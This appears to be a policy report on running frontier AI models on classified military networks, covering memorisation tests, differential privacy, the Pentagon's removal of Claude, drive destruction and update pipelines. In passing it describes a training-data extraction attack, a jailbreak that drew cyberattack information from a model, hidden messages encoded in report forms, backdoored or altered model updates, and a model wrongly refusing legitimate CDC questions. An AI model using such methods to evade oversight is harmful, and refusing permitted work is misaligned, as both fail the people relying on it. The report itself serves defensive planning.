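Even if retraining removed everything the test had found, the weights would still contain passages from 100 secret documents, and a single passage would be enough to keep the weights classified.

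In practice, the reviewer doesn't know how much the test misses. ChatGPT seemed to repeat its training data very rarely until Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a type of prompt that made it do so about 150 times as often. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes recovering more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. Certifying the model on the basis of earlier, ordinary tests would have been a mistake.

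A word-for-word test also misses secrets that the model can express in different words. For example, a model that can name a spy can still reveal the secret even if it can't quote the report where the name appeared.

The best answer to these problems is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one passage can affect the model. The guarantee has the form

P(result with the passage) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

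where P means probability, δ is a very small number, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Google used this method in 2025 to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, with ε of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Including a passage could therefore make any given result at most about 7.4 times as likely, ignoring δ. Google's tests found no memorised text.

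That is much better evidence than a reviewer's failure to find anything. But Google estimated that the model's abilities were about five years behind those of normally trained models, and the guarantee weakens quickly when a secret appears more than once. For a fact in ten passages, ε becomes 20 and the limit rises from 7.4 times to about 485 million times, which is no protection. Important secrets tend to appear in many reports. The government also does not seem to have set an official value of ε at which it would treat weights as unclassified.

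It is easier to keep secrets out of the main weights in the first place. Microsoft's static GPT-4 service reads classified files without learning from them. Where training is worthwhile, engineers can store the changes in an adapter, a small extra file that works alongside the unchanged model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a 35-megabyte adapter for GPT-3, whose own weights took up 350 gigabytes. The site can then classify and destroy the adapter separately, but a small file is much easier to steal. With a daily transfer limit of 1 gigabyte, moving a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days, while a 35-megabyte adapter would use 3.5 per cent of one day's allowance.

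### Reports of use and faults

A developer can see crashes, complaints and signs of misuse as they happen on an ordinary commercial service, but almost none of this on a classified network. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's questions to Claude. The government version of Claude gave each question a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the scoring system couldn't block anything. The company's ban on certain uses was therefore only a contract term. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that when a journalist asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

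The same ruling describes a fault on an unclassified system in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix it. On a classified network, by contrast, the refused question might itself be secret, and the developer might hear only that the model had refused something.

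Raw logs are a bad way to send out more detail because they contain users' questions, and a crash report can include whatever was in the computer's memory at the time. A form with fixed choices is safer because nobody can type a secret into it, but someone could still encode a hidden message in the choices. A form with 20 fields and up to 256 choices per field can hold up to 20 bytes, so 1,000 forms a day could carry 20 kilobytes, or about seven pages of text. A monthly summary of 20 totals, at 4 bytes each, could carry only 80 bytes.

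The totals may also be sensitive, since a jump in use could show that a military operation was about to begin. Delaying their release and reporting them only for the whole network would reduce this risk, probably with little disadvantage to the developer.

For a fault that totals can't explain, a cleared engineer can study the real case inside the network and write an unclassified question that triggers the same failure. A reviewer can read that question like any other document. Contracts obtained by The Intercept allow similar exchanges. Four companies may receive sets of test questions for defence uses, along with briefings on missions and threats. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, also places company engineers with military units. These engineers will learn a lot about how the model fails, and they can use general lessons outside provided they don't disclose any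 secrets. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gets any regular records of use.

### Removing Anthropic's models

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026 is the best public example of a frontier model being withdrawn from classified networks. On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to switch. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove the products from all systems within 180 days. Only Davies could grant an exception, and only for critical work with no alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Commanders were to start with systems for nuclear weapons and missile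 defence.

Davies then issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April that moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). A court had suspended the original orders a week before that memo but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) cites a BBC report from early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

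Michael's figure describes work and gives little information about files. A site can switch all its users to another model in an afternoon and leave the old weights on the server. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that swapping the models was simple. The magazine thought the hardest part would be rewiring everything built around Claude. The Pentagon declined to discuss the details.

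It is not public whether anyone deleted the Claude weights, returned them or kept a copy, or who would check. The order to remove Anthropic's products from every system implies deletion, and most sites probably did delete the files. But in March, Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) found military users delaying the change or preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute was over. The courts might also have reversed the ban. A California judge ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Until the appeals ruling, a manager could have justified keeping an encrypted copy as prudent planning.

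The publicly known checks serve the government's purposes. Contractors had to certify that they had complied by the deadline, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), and reported their use of Anthropic's products through an online form. This helps the Pentagon find software that still depends on Claude. It gives Anthropic very little assurance about its weights, because the contractors report to the government and their reports could miss a copy on a forgotten drive that no running system uses.

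Anthropic had no technical way to check for itself. In a court filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said it could not see a deployed model and had no "kill switch" for it. That was a good answer to the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a war, but the same lack of access also prevents a developer from deleting a model on the network.

### Destroying the drives

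Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, so the data stays on the drive until new data overwrites it. Overwriting the whole drive is unreliable for solid-state drives, which have spare areas the computer can't reach and spread data around to reduce wear. For its own systems, the NSA therefore requires staff to sanitise any storage that has ever held classified information by destroying it. Other agencies have their own rules, though many rely on the NSA's technical standards.

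A separate NSA manual gives the methods for destroying data on storage devices. Its 2020 edition calls for grinding solid-state drives into particles about 2 millimetres across. Staff can demagnetise a hard disk with an approved machine and then physically damage it. AI chips are less of a problem because their working memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

A supervisor, a security officer and the owner of the system must all authorise the destruction. Afterwards the security officer records:

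- the drive's make, model and serial number
- the classification of the data it held
- how staff destroyed it, and who did so
- the names of at least two people who verified the result
- why the remains are leaving, where they are going and the date of approval.

The remains of a destroyed drive may leave the building only after someone verifies the destruction. The weak point is that the people who destroy a drive may also verify the result, so two colleagues can vouch for their own work unless the site adds an outside witness.

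The rule protects the developer as well as the government, because destroying a drive to protect secrets also destroys any weights on it. But that may take years, because a cloud system spreads each file over many drives, keeps spare copies on others and uses the drives until they fail or become obsolete. If the operator encrypted the weights with a key used only for them, it can make them unreadable as soon as it withdraws the model by destroying every copy of the key. Under the NSA's policy, this doesn't replace destroying the drives, but a developer should ask for it anyway.

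A developer may still never see proof that its copies are gone. The destruction records belong to the site and may be classified. In a cloud, they may list thousands of drives without showing which ones held the weights. Even complete records prove only that the listed drives were destroyed, so they cannot rule out an unrecorded copy.

To narrow the gap, the developer can use its contract to ask for the delivery drives' serial numbers and destruction dates, which contain no secrets, and for a signed statement that the operator has destroyed the keys. It can also ask that one of its own cleared employees watch the destruction. Anthropic held a top secret facility clearance, so it could have provided such an employee. Amodei had repeatedly offered the company's help in removing Claude, but whether the Pentagon accepted is not public.

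## Can updates be fast and tightly controlled at the same time?

Updates can be fairly fast and still tightly controlled if a site approves the route in advance, tests each new model once, and automates the repetitive checks. Testing how a new model behaves is the hardest part to speed up.

A developer has to keep sending more than weights. The serving software, which loads the weights and passes questions and answers between the model and its users, needs security fixes. Many developers also run safety classifiers, smaller models that screen questions and answers for prohibited uses.

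A developer releases new model weights perhaps every month or two. Software fixes follow no schedule, and urgent ones can't wait for the next model. Classifiers can need changes within days. In June 2026, Amazon researchers used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Anthropic's model Fable 5 soon after its release, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A developer can change the classifiers on its public service as soon as it has a fix, but on a classified network the fix must first cross the same boundary as new weights and other software.

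### Counting the deliveries

For weights alone, the number of deliveries is

deliveries per year = suppliers × updates per supplier × enclaves

If four suppliers each send six updates a year to five enclaves, there are 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 deliveries a year, or about one every three days. A fifth supplier would add 30, and a sixth enclave would add 24. Monthly updates would double the original 120 to 240. These inputs are illustrative, since the Pentagon doesn't publish the real ones.

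With this many deliveries, even careful staff will make mistakes. If they make a serious mistake in one delivery out of 100, the chance of at least one in a year of 120 deliveries is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or 70 per cent. A site therefore needs a way to withdraw a bad update quickly.

But the 120 deliveries contain only 24 different models. Suppose a full test takes a team two weeks. Testing every delivery separately would take 240 team-weeks a year, while testing each model once would take 48. Each enclave would then only have to check the hashes and confirm that its own copy works. Security officials at each enclave would have to accept test results from another office, which they call reciprocity. An enclave would still need to do some of its own testing if a model can use tools that exist only there.

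### The case for speed

On 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that the latest models could be in service within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and made meeting this deadline a primary criterion for future model purchases. The deadline probably covers classified networks, because the same strategy promises leading models to staff "at all classification levels".

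Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the best argument for this policy when he told reporters that relying on one model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. Vincent quotes him as saying that the military would have been stuck with that model if it had fallen behind. A supplier that releases six updates a year releases one about every 61 days. If each update takes 30 days to reach users, they are a version behind about half the time, and if it takes 60 days, they are almost always behind. Slow updates also leave known faults in service for longer.

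New weights won't fix everything users complain about. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

Having several suppliers also makes the speed of any one update less important. With 24 new models a year, one would arrive every 15 days on average even if each spent 60 days in review. A longer review means that more models are under review at once:

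models under review = models per year × days in review ÷ 365

That is about two models with a 30-day review and four with a 60-day review. The longer review would need more testers and servers, but the same number of new models would arrive each year.

### The case for testing everything

The case for testing every update is that each new set of weights is a different model. A supplier's good record is some reassurance, but the next version could still contain a backdoor or handle classified documents badly. The developer also can't see most failures once the model is in use. Axios reports that Anthropic told an appeals court the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

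Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably behave as people intend. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would treat barriers such as testing and security authorisation as "operational risks".

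Many transfer controls are orders and policies, not statutes, so the board could in principle waive some of them. It is unclear whether a Pentagon board can override rules that apply across the government, such as the national policy on removable media. There is no public sign that the board has waived any transfer rule.

The deadline leaves less time than it seems to, because the model that enters the classified network may not be the public one. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes a custom set of models that Anthropic built for those customers. If a supplier needs two weeks after the public release to prepare a government version, only 16 days remain for testing, transfer and installation.

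Developers could ease this pressure by giving government testers access before the public release. Three weeks of early access would give them 51 days instead of 30. The testers could work at the developer's premises, so the unreleased weights would not have to leave the site.

Waiting a few weeks after a release also helps, because the public and outside researchers find faults that the developer missed, as Amazon did with Fable 5. A much longer delay would add less protection, because nobody can reliably rule out a backdoor even in a year. Thirty days therefore seems reasonable for a routine update from an established supplier, but it is too short for a new supplier's first model or for the first agent allowed to change files on a classified network.

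### How long deployments have taken

The few public dates give only a rough idea of the delays:

| Deployment | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Microsoft's isolated cloud for intelligence agencies | Public release, March 2023 | Microsoft switched on the service, May 2024 | Nearly 14 months |
| o3 on the Venado supercomputer | Public release, April 2025 | Los Alamos announced that it was running, August 2025 | At most four and a half months |
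| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI service | Pentagon announced its plans, December 2025 | Staff could use it, August 2026 | Nearly nine months |

The o3 delivery may have met a 30-day target, since the briefcases arrived at Los Alamos between two and six and a half weeks after the public release. But delivery is only one step, and the laboratory has not said when staff could first use the model.

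ChatGPT's delayed launch on GenAI.mil had nothing to do with a classified boundary, so faster links across such boundaries would not have shortened the delay. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both new models were cleared for Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. In June, OpenAI still expected to launch in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026), but the launch came about eight weeks later. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing but not what caused the delay.

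All of these were first installations. Updates to a running service should be quicker because some of the slowest steps happen only once. Anthropic's vetting for a top secret facility clearance took 18 months, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, but the company did not have to repeat it for each model.

No figures for routine updates on classified networks are public. Hegseth ordered monthly internal reports on the deployment speed of his main AI projects, so the Pentagon should have some. The office responsible for the 30-day target is now called the SIO, and experts have urged it to publish more about its work, as its predecessor did (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

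### Who controls OpenAI's updates?

OpenAI says its cloud-only agreement lets it check for itself that the Pentagon respects its limits on use, including by "running and updating classifiers". The company says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards and that cleared researchers will help improve the system. This could be a good way to handle urgent fixes, because the people who understand a classifier could correct it without waiting for the next model, and they would have a few data centres to update instead of thousands of devices.

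OpenAI does not explain how a new classifier reaches the network or who approves it. If the Pentagon has to approve every file, it can delay or refuse a classifier that blocks something the Pentagon wants to do, which would limit OpenAI's discretion in practice. If OpenAI's staff can install updates without that approval, the company can change how a military system behaves and nobody outside it checks the change.

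The Pentagon has already objected to a supplier having that kind of power. According to the California court, the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic relied on the company having backdoor access to deployed models, and the government retreated from this argument once it was clear that Anthropic had no such access. A route for unreviewed updates would give a supplier something close to that access. OpenAI and the Pentagon could avoid the problem by agreeing on two sets of test questions, one that every new classifier must let through and one that it must block. An update that passed both tests could go into service the same day.

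Public contract documents don't show whether they have done anything like this. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages through a lawsuit and reported no readable terms on how often OpenAI may send updates or who approves them. The four companies' 2025 contracts mention "iterative refinement" of models, which implies new versions but sets no schedule. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents on other companies' classified deployments. In July the Office of Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon had provided "virtually no details" of its agreements.

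The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a released contract version, labelled P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the released version was a draft and that the final contract omits the phrase "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released version was the signed one, then retracted this and promised to provide the correct version later.

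OpenAI and the Pentagon know what they signed and give matching accounts of it, but both had reason to disown an embarrassing phrase, and neither had released the final text when The Intercept published its report. The 27 February agreement for classified networks has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but all the text under it is redacted. So OpenAI has probably agreed to keep refining models for the Pentagon, on terms that outsiders can't see.

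### Couriers or a standing link

A standing one-way link would replace the at least 120 drives that couriers would carry at 120 deliveries a year. If each model is 5 terabytes, a 1-gigabit link would be in use for about 1,330 hours a year, or 15 per cent of the time. A 100-megabit link would be too slow, because it would need 556 days to carry a year's deliveries.

The link reduces the risk of theft in transit, but it concentrates trust in the signing keys and the link's administrators. If the link accepts any file with a valid signature, someone with a stolen key and access to the sending server could deliver an altered model to all five enclaves in a little over two days. The stolen key would also work against sites that receive drives, but the attacker would have to tamper with five separate deliveries. An administrator could do similar damage by adding a new trusted key or loosening the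 filter's rules.

A site can automate the copying and hash checks without automating the decision to use a model. It could require one signature from the developer and another from the government's testing team, so that one stolen key would not be enough to get a model accepted. Two people at the site would then approve the installation. They could start with one enclave and watch the model for a week before installing it in the other four. Any change to the link's keys or rules should also require two administrators.

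Getting a link approved is slow, and the NSA's stricter requirements also affect cost, performance and procedures, according to Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*. A link is still the better choice for a network that expects 120 deliveries a year. Couriers can carry the models until officials approve the link, and remain a backup afterwards.

### Sending less

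Developers can also reduce the amount of data they send:

| What the developer sends | Reduction in data | What the site has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the files that changed | Large for software, usually small for retrained weights | The complete set of files against the new signed list |
| The differences between old and new weights | Depends on how much training changed the numbers | That the rebuilt files match the signed list exactly |
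| Small add-on weights | Very large | The add-on, the model it belongs to, and how the two behave together |
| Text instructions and settings | Very large | The text, which a person can read |

Sending only changed files works poorly for weights because further training usually alters numbers throughout the model. Every file then has a new hash, even if most of the changes are tiny. Sending the differences between the old and new weights can help because small changes often compress well. The site's computer applies the differences to the old weights and hashes the result. The site needs an exact copy of the old version and has to trust one more program. It still has to test the new model as thoroughly as if it had received the whole file.

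Add-on weights save far more. The 35-megabyte adapter for GPT-3 was one ten-thousandth the size of the model and would cross a 1-gigabit link in under a second. But an add-on can change the model's behaviour while the original weights still match the developer's signature, so checking only those weights would miss the change. The developer should sign a single list that names both the add-on and the exact model it belongs to.

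Testers also have to try the model and its add-ons together. If users can switch five add-ons on and off independently, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations to test, so a site should approve a few named combinations and block the rest. A new generation of model with a different design can't be delivered as an add-on, so it has to arrive as a complete set of weights.

Plain text may be the best option for the most urgent fixes. Some safeguards are written instructions to the model or lists of forbidden subjects, and a data transfer officer can read a changed page in minutes. Users can often get around written instructions, which makes them a weaker safeguard than a good classifier. But a site could install the new text the day somebody finds a fault, while its testers are still checking the replacement classifier.
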